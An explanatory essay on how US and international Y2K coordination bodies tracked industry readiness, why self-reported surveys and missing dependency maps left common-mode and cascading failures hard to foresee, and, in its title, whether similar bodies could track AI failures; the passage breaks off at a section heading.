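# Y2K coordination bodies, their maps of dependence between industries, and whether similar bodies could track AI failures

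## The year 2000 fault and why separate repairs were not enough

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in computer programs and chips that stored only the last two digits of the year, so they read 2000, stored as 00, as 1900. Programmers began storing years this way in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and data had to fit on 80-column punched cards. The practice continued after punched cards fell out of use, partly because new programs had to work with old data and partly because programmers did not expect their work to run for thirty years. As 1 January 2000 approached, companies and governments turned to remediation, which meant finding the systems that had the fault, repairing or replacing them, and testing the result. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), who had run the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500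 billion but added that the evidence for the figure is thin.

The year 2000 fault threatened a great many systems on the same night, whereas most software errors affect one system at a time. The industries at risk also relied on each other. A bank could repair every program it owned and still open in January without electricity or telephone lines, because it did not control repairs at the power and telephone companies. Governments therefore set up temporary bodies to track each industry's progress and, more ambitiously, to work out how one industry's failure would affect the others.

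### From a wrong year to a wrong result

A payroll program that stores years as two digits works out a child's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, the calculation is 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. The program may halt at the negative age, or it may drop the minus sign and treat the child as 95. Thomas reports that the payroll software of the German Opera in Berlin calculated an age of 95 in this way in January 2000, and that some employees lost a state subsidy for families with children. Interest periods, expiry dates and maintenance intervals are calculated by the same subtraction. A video shop in New York State billed one customer $91,250 for a film, which is a hundred years' rental at $2.50 a day.

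A wrong date could do harm by stopping a machine, which was at least obvious, or by making it pass on false results while it kept running. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers, unable to process the date, shut the reactor down. Nine British hospitals used a laboratory system called PathLAN, which had worked properly for a decade. From January 2000 it miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Laboratories told some women at high risk that they needed no further testing. Nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

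In *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for the US Congress, Nunno (1999) warned that even a corrected system could take in bad dates from an uncorrected one and corrupt its own database. The bad data might come from a private firm or another country.

Two repaired systems could still interpret the same date differently. The thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century, such as reading 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s. If a bank used that rule and its insurer split the centuries at 30 instead of 20, a mortgage with the end year "25" would end in 1925 in the bank's system and in 2025 in the insurer's. Both firms could pass their own tests and truthfully report that they were ready.

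Auditors therefore came to insist on end-to-end testing, in which all the systems behind one function run together. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly called for such tests. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, Willemssen (1998), its director for civil agencies' information systems, gave the example of an electronic payment under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The payment might cross the networks of the health department, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, Willemssen (1999) told Congress that making each critical system compliant did not by itself ensure that the function it served would continue.

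### Cascades and shared faults

Trouble in one industry can spread to others that depend on it. A *dependency* exists when one service needs another to work. For example, a bank needs telephone lines to send payments, and a telephone exchange needs electricity. An *interdependency* is a dependency that runs both ways, like the one between telephones and electricity, because power companies also use telecommunications to control the distribution of electricity.

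In a *cascade*, a failure passes from one service to others that depend on it. Suppose the year 2000 fault stops a power station. The telephone exchange runs on its batteries until they are flat, then the lines go dead and the bank can no longer send payments. This can happen even if the telephone company and the bank have repaired every fault in their own systems.

In a *common-mode failure*, several systems fail together because they share a cause, not because one brought down another. For example, a power company, a telephone company and a bank might each have their own copy of the date fault, and all three would stop at midnight. This happened to card terminals made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC, which checked four working days ahead when processing a sale. In the last days of December 1999, that period extended into 2000, and terminals in thousands of British shops began rejecting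 valid cards, each because of its own copy of the fault.

Reliability engineers usually call this a common cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. It describes looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or procedures. For Y2K, the root cause was the two-digit year, and the coupling factor was that nearly everyone had adopted this convention and everyone used the same calendar.

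Batteries, spare lines and second suppliers help against a cascade, but they do little against a common-mode failure if the spare is a copy of the original. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC), the UN-backed body for cooperation between countries, warned in 1999 that if one of the small controllers that run factory machinery failed, a backup of similar design would fail in the same way.

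A related date fault had already shown how such failures happen and how a warning could help. Control software at an aluminium plant could not handle day 366 of 1996, a leap year, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control.

The two kinds can also combine. An emergency generator protects an exchange against a power cut, unless the generator's controller has the fault and stops the same night.

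A *dependency map* is a record of which services need which others, detailed enough to trace the effects of a failure. The number of possible one-way dependencies grows quickly, from six among three services to ninety among ten. For each actual dependency, a useful map would also show how long the service can manage without its supplier and what substitutes it has. Such a map helps in tracing cascades, but it will miss common-mode failures unless it also lists the parts that services share, since two firms that never deal with each other may have bought the same controller.

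### Ten services that are each 99% safe

Without a shared cause, many services are very unlikely to fail at once. Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* fail is C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* services out of ten. Adding the results for *k* from five to ten gives the chance that at least five fail in the same week, which is about 2.4 in 100 million.

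If a tenth of each service's risk comes from one cause that all ten share, each service still has a 1% chance of failing, with 0.9% from its own faults and 0.1% from the shared cause. But there is now about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shared cause would take down all ten services together. That is some 40,000 times as likely as five or more independent failures in the same week.

| | All risk independent | One tenth of the risk shared |
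|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given service works all week | 99% | 99% |
| Average number of failures per week | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Chance that five or more fail together | about 2.4 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

This is the beta-factor model of reliability engineering, which splits an item's failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part. Beta is the common-cause share, here 0.1. Rausand describes the model as the most widely used for common cause failure and a preferred one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for control systems. The standard's checklist of about 40 questions yields a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. A beta of 0.1 is therefore at the high end for industrial equipment, but the conclusion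 does not depend on a beta that high. With a beta of 1%, the chance that all ten services fail together is still about 1 in 10,000, roughly 4,000 times the chance if failures were independent.

Y2K coordinators relied mainly on the *readiness report*, a statement of how far an organisation or industry has got with remediation and contingency plans. As the first row of the table shows, each service in both columns can truthfully report that it is 99% ready, so a reader cannot tell from ten such reports which column the country is in. Past experience is not much better for telling them apart. Some service fails in 9.6% of weeks in one case and 8.7% in the other, a gap that few people would notice, and the week in which everything fails comes on average once in 19 years. Zio (2025) warns in a lecture on dependent failures that analysts who leave them out grossly underestimate risk.

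The model is crude. As Rausand points out, its shared cause takes down every item or none, whereas the Y2K fault would have stopped some services and spared others, depending on who had repaired their systems. Nobody knew the right beta either, because Y2K was a one-off event with no past data. Engineers have since tried to improve the model for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to software failures in digital control systems. But the basic point holds without an exact beta, and it applies to any shared part, such as a clock chip or an AI model that many firms rent from one supplier.

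Many of the reports were also false. The Defense Department's inspector general estimated that almost three quarters of the critical systems reported as compliant in November 1997 lacked the required certification, according to Willemssen. The Agriculture Department had counted as compliant 15 replacement systems that were still in development or only planned. The worst case was at the agency that ran Medicare, which relied on 54 critical systems operated by outside organisations. All 54 were reported compliant at the end of 1998, but independent reviewers found that none was ready, Willemssen told Congress. Checking could correct false reports, but it could not, on its own, supply the missing information about shared causes and dependencies.

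### What the US government knew beforehand

In July 1996 President Clinton created the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, with places for ten members from the federal government and ten from outside (Federal Register, 1997). The commission spent fifteen months studying power, telecommunications, finance, transport, water and other essential services. *Critical Foundations* (1997), its report, warned that a minor disturbance could cascade into a regional outage, and that technical complexity might hide interdependencies until a major failure exposed them.

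The first warning had a precedent in January 1990, when one line of incorrect code set off a cascade through 114 of AT&T's telephone switches and brought down the company's long-distance service.

The commission reported that the details were mostly unknown. Government and the energy companies had worked on the physical security of energy supplies in the 1980s, but had not studied how energy and other industries depended on each other. No organisation had a clear picture of the whole natural gas pipeline system. Deregulation had brought new intermediaries into telecommunications and electricity, which made the links between those two industries and finance "even more opaque and complicated". Nobody had built computer models that could systematically analyse the security risks of large telephone networks, and full-scale testing was not feasible. The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure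 Protection had run simulation exercises with senior people from industry and government, and concluded that much more work was needed. It called for modelling tools to study interdependence, as part of a research budget that would double to $500 million in fiscal year 1999.

In October 1997, with 26 months to go, the United States had a good general account of interdependence but no dependency map. The commission recognised that Y2K could affect every infrastructure, but left it aside because solving it was outside its mission, which centred on deliberate attack. It worried instead that Y2K repairs would give many outsiders, some of them foreign contractors, access to companies' most important programs.

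Without a map of how industries depended on each other, people could overestimate or underestimate that dependence. Thomas later judged that systems had been less tightly interdependent than people feared, and gave this as one reason why the expected cascades did not happen, but nobody had the evidence to say so in 1997.

The government's answer to the commission was The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), known as PDD-63 and dated 22 May 1998. It told federal agencies to plan the protection of the infrastructure they ran themselves, and it opened a dialogue with industry towards a national plan. The goal, as the Congressional Research Service (2001) summarised it, was to protect the nation's critical infrastructure by 2003. That was a reasonable timetable for a long-term security programme, but the date change was only 19 months away. Whatever anyone was to learn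 about dependencies in time for it had to come from bodies set up for Y2K itself, or from the industries. In order of starting date, these were:

- **1997:** Action 2000, the British government's Y2K agency, which took part in mapping the United Kingdom's essential services.
- **4 February 1998:** the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, the US coordinating body.
- **April 1998:** the US Senate's special committee on the problem.
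- **1998 and 1999:** the checks and joint tests that power, telephone and financial firms ran.
- **February 1999:** the IYCC, under UN auspices and with World Bank funding.
- **1999:** the Information Coordination Center (ICC), the US centre that collected status reports around the date change.

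## The President's Council and its reports on each industry

President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998, almost 23 months before the date change. Its chair, John Koskinen, had recently been deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management. During 1999 the council published four summaries of each industry's progress on repairs. The summaries gave the public a national picture of readiness, but their method was poorly suited to finding out how a failure in one industry would affect another.

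### A coordinator with no power over companies

Executive Order 13073, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), created the council and gave Koskinen considerable influence inside the government. Every executive department had to send a representative with enough authority to commit its resources, and agency heads had to supply the information and staff he asked for. But the order required agencies only to "cooperate" with the private operators of banks, telephone networks, transport and power stations. It did not authorize Koskinen to demand companies' test results, inspect their systems or set them deadlines.

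He also wanted the independent regulators on the council, although they usually resist direction from the White House. The Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) agreed to join. They could use their own powers over the firms they supervised, but their membership did not give the council any of those powers.

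Koskinen thought orders would not have worked anyway. In *The Lessons of Y2K*, an interview with Government Technology after the date change, he said the council had no time to tell people what to do, even if it had wanted to. It presented itself as a facilitator, and he found that companies cooperated once they believed this.

The council's first task was to decide which industries mattered. In his 2020 Government Executive article, *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen says members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause serious trouble for the country. They began with electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and ended up with 25 areas, including drug companies, chemical companies and water treatment. A dependency map starts with a list of services like this one, but it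 would also have had to cover up to 600 one-way dependencies among the 25 areas.

In April 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor where Willemssen worked, recommended organising the effort by economic sector. It wanted a forum of public and private representatives for each major sector, and a "comprehensive picture of the nation's year 2000 readiness". This was to include the risks from international links and from the failure of critical infrastructure components, so it would cover failures that spread between industries as well as each industry's own repairs.

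The council then set up more than 25 sector working groups, where federal agencies met with each industry's trade associations. The Energy Department covered oil, gas and electricity, for example, and the Federal Reserve covered finance. The associations could reach thousands of companies that no federal agency dealt with directly, but many associations were reluctant. Koskinen recalls them objecting that their work was lobbying and writing policy papers, and that they had never organised operations.

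GAO eventually marked its recommendation of a national picture as implemented because the working groups and quarterly summaries had greatly improved knowledge of key industries' readiness. In its note closing the recommendation, GAO did not mention any study of how the failure of an infrastructure would affect the industries that relied on it.

### Why companies kept quiet

In July 1998, Koskinen told reporters that "no one has enough hard data to make an estimate at this stage" (Koskinen, 1998, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*). Companies had some of the data, but their lawyers were advising them not to share it. Almost as soon as Koskinen started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him they feared that companies might face antitrust charges if they exchanged Y2K information with competitors. They also feared that a company might be sued by anyone who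 had relied on its information if it proved wrong.

Suppose a large telephone company tests a common make of switch and finds nothing wrong. If it tells a smaller company, which then skips its own test and loses service in January, the smaller company may sue. The large company gains nothing by sharing the result, so both companies test the same switch separately. If the large company finds a fault and keeps quiet, the smaller one may never learn of it. Silence was especially harmful for common-mode failures, where all users could learn from one user's discovery, as the aluminium plant's sister plant in Tasmania was alerted by its failure in 1996.

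President Clinton proposed a "good Samaritan" law in July 1998. Koskinen told Congress that if it could do only one thing about Y2K, it should pass this bill. There was no time for the usual hearings and floor debate, so the bill needed unanimous consent in both houses, which it received. Nunno records that it became law on 19 October 1998 as the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act.

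The act gave companies limited protection when they shared information about Y2K readiness, test results and repairs. Koskinen (1999) told the House of Representatives in November, in *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, that the act also guaranteed that companies' answers to the industry surveys made for the council would stay confidential.

The act did not require anyone to disclose anything, and it did not settle who would pay if a system failed. Six months later, Congress was still considering separate bills to limit liability for Y2K failures themselves. Because answers to the council's surveys were confidential, a hospital could not look up what its drug supplier had said. It had to ask the supplier and hope for a frank reply.

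The council credited the act with getting companies to share information. In its final report, which Willemssen summarised in September 2000, it cited several large telecommunications companies that offered to share information with smaller ones. Power industry leaders began holding regional conferences where local distributors could learn about faulty chips and testing methods. But the act passed only about fourteen months before 2000 began.

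### From one company's answer to a national summary

In the same month, October 1998, Koskinen told the working groups to begin assessing their industries. He supplied a guide of core questions for the trade associations to include in their surveys. An imaginary oil company with 200 systems to check shows what happened to an answer:

1. The company works out how much it has completed in each phase of remediation. The core questions asked for percentages for assessment, renovation, validation and implementation, which meant finding the faults, repairing them, testing the repairs and putting the systems back into use. If the company has tested 80 of its 200 systems, it answers 40% for validation.
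2. Its trade association adds this answer to those of other members and calculates an industry figure. The company's name normally disappears here.
3. The association gives the result to the working group, where the Energy Department prepares the industry's entry.
4. The council combines the entries from all the working groups in a quarterly summary, which it publishes.

Some oil and gas representatives feared that the public would panic if they reported being only 40% done. Koskinen told them that people would believe an industry that admitted this, because one that meant to lie would claim to have finished. They would then also believe the industry when it later reported that it had finished.

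An industry average does not show how the unfinished work is distributed. The average is 70% if ten companies have each completed 70% of their work, and also if seven have finished and three have not started. The second industry is in much more danger of losing three companies, and if one of them supplies a whole region, its customers have a problem that does not appear in the average.

Counting companies can mislead in the same way, because they differ in size. GAO surveyed 413 airports and received 334 replies. About a third of those expected to finish their Y2K work by 30 June 1999. Willemssen told Congress in April that most of the rest were small, but that they included 26 of the country's 50 largest airports. For travellers, the figure for the largest airports is more useful than the overall share.

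Missing replies could matter even more. The Department of Veterans Affairs asked 384 pharmaceutical firms about their readiness, and 52% replied. Of those, 32% reported that they were compliant, which is about 17% of all the firms asked. Even if every answer was accurate, the true share of compliant firms could have been anywhere from 17% to about 65%, depending on how many of the firms that didn't reply were compliant.

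The form's core questions, as Willemssen describes them, covered a company's own progress. He mentions none about its dependencies, including suppliers in other industries. In January 1999 Koskinen asked the working groups to add who had run each survey, how many organisations they had approached and how many had replied. These details made it easier to judge a survey's quality but did not connect one industry's answers to another's.

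Some industries' answers were checked more carefully than others. Federal bank examiners looked at the institutions they supervised and found that the vast majority were doing satisfactory work. Government agencies audited a selection of the results reported in electric power and, according to Koskinen, found no major discrepancies. GAO judged that state insurance regulators generally began checking late and did too little, so most of the reassuring reports about insurers relied on the insurers' own statements. Koskinen also said that most organisations had independent reviewers for their own tests. The council had no inspectors of its own, whereas Britain arranged independent assessments of its essential services.

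### What the summaries reported

The first summary came out on 7 January 1999. In a release published by the FTC, the council said it was increasingly confident that there would be no large-scale disruption in banking, power or telecommunications. But many trade associations had only begun to question their members. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, that the summary almost exclusively described how the sectors were coordinating their work and had little quantitative information on readiness.

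GAO called the summary a good step but found the picture substantially incomplete. The council had no assessment of local law enforcement or the maritime industry. It gave a general judgement of drinking water and health care, without figures such as the average share of compliant systems. Some surveys had too few replies to show whether they represented the industry. These gaps made the summary less useful for studying dependencies between industries, since a hospital needs water and a port needs ships.

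The second summary, in April 1999, reported that 93% of the federal government's most important systems were ready. Most large companies in most industries were in good condition or soon would be, according to Government Executive's *Federal Y2K czar offers upbeat assessment* (1999). Koskinen acknowledged that there was relatively little information about smaller companies, and he worried that many of them, along with many local governments, were waiting to see what broke.

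Koskinen also expected relatively low compliance in hospitals and doctors' offices, but he worried mostly about their finances. Much of the problem was in record keeping, so a hospital might be able to treat its patients and still close because it could not collect payment. A dependency map would have supported this kind of reasoning for every industry, but here it came from Koskinen's remarks at a news conference.

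Another of the 1999 summaries put numbers on the laggards. IndustryWeek's *White House reports Y2K improvement still some concerns* gives its main findings:

| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| Small businesses | 28% did not intend to prepare; about 850,000 firms could face problems |
| Counties | About 25% had no Y2K plan |
| Smaller local health-care facilities | 15% were not ready |
| Local educational facilities | Only 28% reported that their most important systems were compliant |

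In November Koskinen told the House that 99% of the nation's electricity supply and 99.6% of its banks were ready, as were all the local and long-distance telephone companies that served over 90% of the public. The fourth and last summary appeared a few days later. According to Computerworld's *White House declares key infrastructure Y2K ready*, it expressed high confidence in finance, energy, transport and telecommunications, but officials still lacked solid information on small businesses and small chemical firms, so a waterworks that bought its chlorine from a small firm would have learned little about that supplier from the four summaries.

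Coverage had improved by the last summary, which included railways, health-care providers, drug companies and emergency telephone services, some of which GAO had listed as missing in January. The remaining gaps were mostly among small organisations, which were harder for trade associations to reach and less likely to have staff working on Y2K. These organisations still mattered to others, because a small firm may be the only supplier of something a large one needs.

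The figures for power, telephones and banks were encouraging, but they could not show whether the remaining 1% of the electricity supply served an unimportant area or a major telephone exchange.

### Where the government did trace dependencies

The government came closest to a dependency map in its own programmes. In 1998 federal agencies and the states listed the data exchanges between them and recorded who ran each end. Koskinen told reporters that testing these exchanges would provide the first hard information about the states, because if an exchange worked, the systems behind it very probably did too. He expected the monthly results to show which federal programmes and states were causing delays.

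In April 1999 an official at the General Services Administration, which was collecting the results, said that 70% of the exchanges were compliant. The official would not give any supporting documents to GAO, the government's own auditor, and the agency refused GAO access to the database. GAO therefore could not verify the condition of the connections, although the government had a detailed list of them.

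OMB took a broader approach in March 1999, after GAO had urged the council to set government-wide priorities. OMB named 42 programmes whose failure would do the most harm, such as food stamps and Medicare, and later added one more. For each programme, a lead agency had to identify every partner needed to deliver the service, check that each partner had an adequate Y2K plan and help those that did not. The agency worked back from the service people receive to the organisations behind it, as one would to map a single service's dependencies. About a quarter of the programmes depended on state governments. In early 1999, federal agencies had no readiness report for 33 of 51 state systems that determined eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

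OMB could require this work because it was dealing with federal agencies. The council relied on conversations with private industry. In December 1998 Koskinen formed a Senior Advisors Group of company heads from the main sectors to advise on issues that crossed industries. They agreed to share their industries' emergency plans with the council. During 1999 the council also held round tables on food, medicines, medical supplies and public transport, where participants discussed contingency plans, according to Willemssen's record of the council's responses to GAO.

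Some of the resulting information would have belonged on a map of dependence between industries. When the last summary appeared, officials pointed out that wholesalers and retailers held enough food for 60 to 90 days. A planner could use that figure to estimate how long shops could manage if food factories stopped but lorries and electricity were still available to move and store the food. The figure doesn't cover the shops' dependence on transport and electricity.

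The council also asked the U.S. Department of Commerce to study the whole economy. The department's report, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), concluded that single events almost never affect total output for very long in an economy as large and resilient as America's, and that Y2K would be no exception. This forecast was more useful to a finance ministry than to a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a generator, because a region could lose electricity for several days without much effect on the nation's annual output.

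The council published its final report, *The Journey to Y2K*, on 29 March 2000, two days before it closed. According to The IT Law Wiki, the report was meant to review the size of the problem, how the council was organised, the initiatives it sponsored and the overall results. These aims did not include analysing how failures could pass between industries. By then that question was no longer urgent for Y2K, but it still mattered for the wider infrastructure protection programme begun under PDD-63.

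### Whether the council could trust what it was told

Koskinen said it was one of the myths of Y2K that self-reported figures could not be trusted. He told the House in November 1999 that if companies were behaving like students who grade their own papers, they should all have claimed total compliance long ago and avoided months of bad publicity. Instead, some admitted in the surveys that they were behind their competitors or their industry's targets. He thought the promise of confidentiality made candid answers much more likely.

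This is good evidence that many companies were not lying, but an honest company can still be wrong about its own systems. Independent reviewers had to correct the reports on Medicare's 54 outside systems. GAO found a milder version of the problem at the Environmental Protection Agency, which counted 57 systems as compliant before their independent checks were finished. Auditors could inspect these government programmes, but nobody made comparable checks for much of private industry, so the absence of scandals there is weak evidence that the figures were right.

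In January 1999 GAO suggested that the council consider asking for a law to compel disclosure if voluntary surveys did not produce the necessary information. It also wanted trade associations to name the companies that had replied, which would put pressure on the others without revealing anyone's answers. Koskinen encouraged the associations to do so and reported that participation rose after some did.

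Requiring companies to report might not have produced better information. Stock-market rules already required public companies to disclose serious Y2K risks, yet their March 1998 statements contained disappointingly little detail, and some companies omitted Y2K because they did not consider it a material threat. A new law would also have taken time to pass and enforce. Given the deadline, Koskinen had a strong case for starting with voluntary reports, but a weaker one for relying on them without more independent checks, at least in industries on which many others depended.

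GAO, which had earlier been critical, assessed the council much more favourably after the date change. In his September 2000 review, Willemssen called the council's role essential and praised its partnerships with more than 250 organisations. The Energy Department, for instance, said that working with the power industry's reliability council had let it monitor progress and address companies' concerns about privacy and competition. During the date change, eleven private organisations supplied the ICC with reports on their industries.

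The review relied heavily on people who had taken part. GAO invited 22 of them to a meeting and asked 24 agencies for their lessons. Nine agencies sent formal ones, and GAO did not assess whether those documents were valid. Its praise is therefore good evidence that the participants found the cooperation useful, but it does not show whether the industry surveys were accurate.

The council had predicted no large-scale disruption in banking, power or telecommunications, the big industries where its information was best, and none occurred. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview that January, Koskinen took the quiet date change as proof that the repairs had worked. The outcome also fits Thomas's view that systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. Because no major industry failed, the date change did not test how well anyone understood what such a failure would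 do to the rest.

A few small faults crossed from one organisation to another. Ten minutes after midnight Greenwich time, a weather display system that a contractor maintained for the Federal Aviation Administration began giving the year as 2010. It rejected data from the National Weather Service and failed to update information going to 13 flight service stations. Medicare had a larger problem with bad dates from outside. By mid-February its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. Contractors returned such claims to the senders. The agency traced most of them to health-care providers that had not upgraded their systems. Koskinen had been worried about health-care providers' preparations since the spring.

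## The Senate special committee's own assessment

The US Senate voted unanimously on 2 April 1998 to create a special committee on the year 2000 problem, two months after President Clinton set up the President's Council. Robert Bennett, a Republican from Utah, chaired it, and Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, was vice-chairman. The Senate asked the committee to study how the Y2K fault could affect government and private industry, and to recommend action to Congress by 29 February 2000. The committee could question witnesses in public, and it tried to judge for itself how ready each industry was. Its assessments were mostly right about the largest American industries and too pessimistic about other countries.

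### What hearings and letters could achieve

The committee could recommend laws but had no authority to send bills to the full Senate. Senate leaders therefore chose members who also sat on committees with that authority, such as Judiciary and Armed Services. Bennett introduced the bill that led to the Disclosure Act, and Dodd helped pass a second law, in July 1999, to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits.

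Otherwise the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem relied on publicity. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), says the committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters. Most hearings dealt with one industry or level of government. The committee used the letters to tell companies that Congress was watching, and believed they helped move responsibility for Y2K from technical staff to senior managers.

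Some of this pressure produced information that nobody had collected before. In March 1998 Senator Jon Kyl, who soon joined the committee, wrote to the Federal Communications Commission with concerns about the lack of industry-wide tests of telephone networks. He suggested that an existing advisory council could assess the problem. On 30 July, the day before testifying to the committee, the commission announced that the head of AT&T would lead that council. The council presented its first findings in January 1999.

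In October 1998 an analyst from the consultancy Gartner Group told the committee that about half of chemical companies would have at least one critical failure, such as a halt in production or a danger to health. The Chemical Manufacturers Association later told the committee's staff that this testimony had prompted it to run its own survey of the industry.

No industry-wide data on electricity existed when the committee held its first energy hearing in June 1998, so its staff surveyed five large electricity companies and five large oil and gas companies. All ten expected to finish on time, but only two had finished looking for faults and none had completed its contingency plans. The companies also lacked information about their suppliers' readiness.

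Publicity had little effect on the food industry. Trade associations, manufacturers and retailers gave many reasons for not sending witnesses, and in February 1999 the committee still could not tell how prepared the industry was.

### Pressure on the Securities and Exchange Commission

The committee's longest campaign started in a banking subcommittee that Bennett chaired, before the committee was formed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced the stock-market rules on disclosing serious risks, so it could require statements about Y2K that the President's Council could only request.

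At a hearing in July 1997, the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, told the subcommittee that existing rules were sufficient and that the market would punish unprepared companies more severely than any regulator. Dodd disagreed because the damage might begin before the market reacted. In November, Bennett introduced a bill that would have made public companies disclose five kinds of Y2K information, whether or not they considered it important to investors. The SEC asked for a chance to solve the problem without a new law, and in January 1998 its staff published a bulletin reminding companies of their existing duties.

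The reminder achieved little. A research firm found that by 17 April nearly half of the 250 largest public companies had disclosed nothing, or too little to be useful. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later reported that many companies had indicated in private that they would rather pay an SEC fine for staying silent than see their share price fall.

Bennett called the SEC back in June 1998, and on 4 August it published a stricter, enforceable interpretation of the rules. Many companies had assumed they needed to mention Y2K only if repairs were expensive. The SEC now told them to consider what would happen if they did not make the repairs. For example, a large company might spend only $1 million repairing its billing system but could lose most of its income for weeks if that system failed. Under the new interpretation, the possible loss determined whether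 the company had to tell investors.

Bennett got the SEC to change its policy by threatening legislation, which Congress never had to pass. By the third quarter of 1998, far more companies mentioned Y2K in their statements, but many still revealed little of significance, and neither Bennett nor the SEC could make them candid.

### Why the committee could not predict the outcome

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its first report on 24 February 1999. In the covering letter, Bennett and Dodd called the committee one of the best-informed bodies in existence but admitted that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000. The committee told the rest of the Senate that "the data simply does not exist."

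The committee judged finance better prepared than nearly every other industry and expected telephone service to continue without significant problems. It thought health care was well behind in its preparations. It considered electricity the most important industry because little else works without it. It thought local power cuts were possible but a long national blackout was unlikely.

The first report also listed more dependencies than the council's first summary had. Power companies depended on telephone, radio and satellite links to control the grid, on pipelines for gas and oil, and on railways for coal, which generated 51% of the country's electricity. Hospitals and food shops depended on frequent deliveries because they kept small stocks. The United States imported nearly half its oil, and Gartner estimated that Venezuela, its largest foreign supplier, was at least nine months behind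 in its repairs. A manager from the satellite operator INTELSAT said that an international call would fail if the ground network at either end had the fault, even if the satellite operator had repaired everything.

This list was useful, but it was not a dependency map, and it did not show how long each service could manage without its supplier. It also lacked the most important number, how many power companies would have to fail before the whole grid was in danger. The committee found no comprehensive study of this, though some experts thought a very small percentage might be enough if the companies were in key locations.

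Data was lacking partly because companies were secretive. Many trade associations kept their survey results from the public and the committee. The committee also distrusted the results it did see, and compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. Koskinen rejected that comparison in November.

Even complete openness between companies would have left some uncertainty about untested equipment. A single circuit board could contain 20 to 50 chips from several makers, and a supplier might use different chips in two devices with the same name, model number and year. An engineer who tested one device therefore could not be sure that the other would behave the same way.

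### More confidence at home, less abroad

The second report came out in September 1999, about 100 days before the date change. Apatow (1999), in *U.S. Senate Y2K Report*, published long extracts from it for a humanitarian organisation that he ran. The committee had become more confident about the United States, although several groups were still behind:

| | February 1999 | September 1999 |
|---|---|---|
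| Electricity | About half of utilities had finished remediation | 30 of 103 nuclear plants expected to finish after 30 September |
| Telephones | Over 80% of public network systems tested | Smaller carriers behind; concern about companies' own switchboards |
| Health care | 64% of hospitals had no plans to test their repairs | Rural and inner-city hospitals, nursing homes and doctors' offices still at high risk |
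| Emergency call centres | Fewer than 10% had answered a survey | 37% ready in June |
| Small businesses | Over 40% planned to do nothing | 28% planned to do nothing |

The committee also remained concerned about links between organisations. GCN's *Cautions still run high over systems readiness* (1999) reports that the committee found eight states and Washington, D.C. unprepared to run federal programmes, and that Bennett said lawmakers were worried about the outside bodies that exchanged data with federal agencies.

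The committee was now most worried about other countries, particularly Russia, China, Italy and several oil producers. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported the committee's warning that computer failures there could raise energy prices, interrupt supplies and even cause a mild economic downturn in the United States.

Much of the evidence came from the State Department's inspector general, whose staff had assessed 161 countries. About half of them had a medium or high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. Among 98 developing countries, between 52 and 68 had a medium or high risk in at least one of these industries.

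The inspector general added that developing countries used fewer computers in these industries, which might make long failures less likely. But according to the committee's report, poorer countries also had less money and fewer experts for repairs, so a fault that a rich country could fix in hours might last for weeks. This argument was reasonable, but it concerned only how long failures would last. To estimate how many there would be, the committee needed to know how much equipment in each country used dates and what that equipment did.

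The available rankings of countries' Y2K readiness were poor, and two of them disagreed about Russia and the Netherlands. Howard Rubin, a computer scientist, scored each country's repairs against the progress it should have made by then, with 1.00 meaning on schedule. In the table of his scores that the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published in February 1999, both countries had 0.83. But the research firm Gartner put the Netherlands in its safest group, where it expected 15% of organisations to have a critical failure, and Russia in its worst, where it expected 66%. The committee called such data imprecise at best, but thought that imperfect figures at the time were more useful than perfect ones a year later.

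Other outsiders made similar judgements. When the IYCC predicted that date errors would have only a limited effect on national infrastructure, an analyst at one consultancy told Computerworld it was "ridiculous" to believe that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready.

### Expected calm and surprising calm

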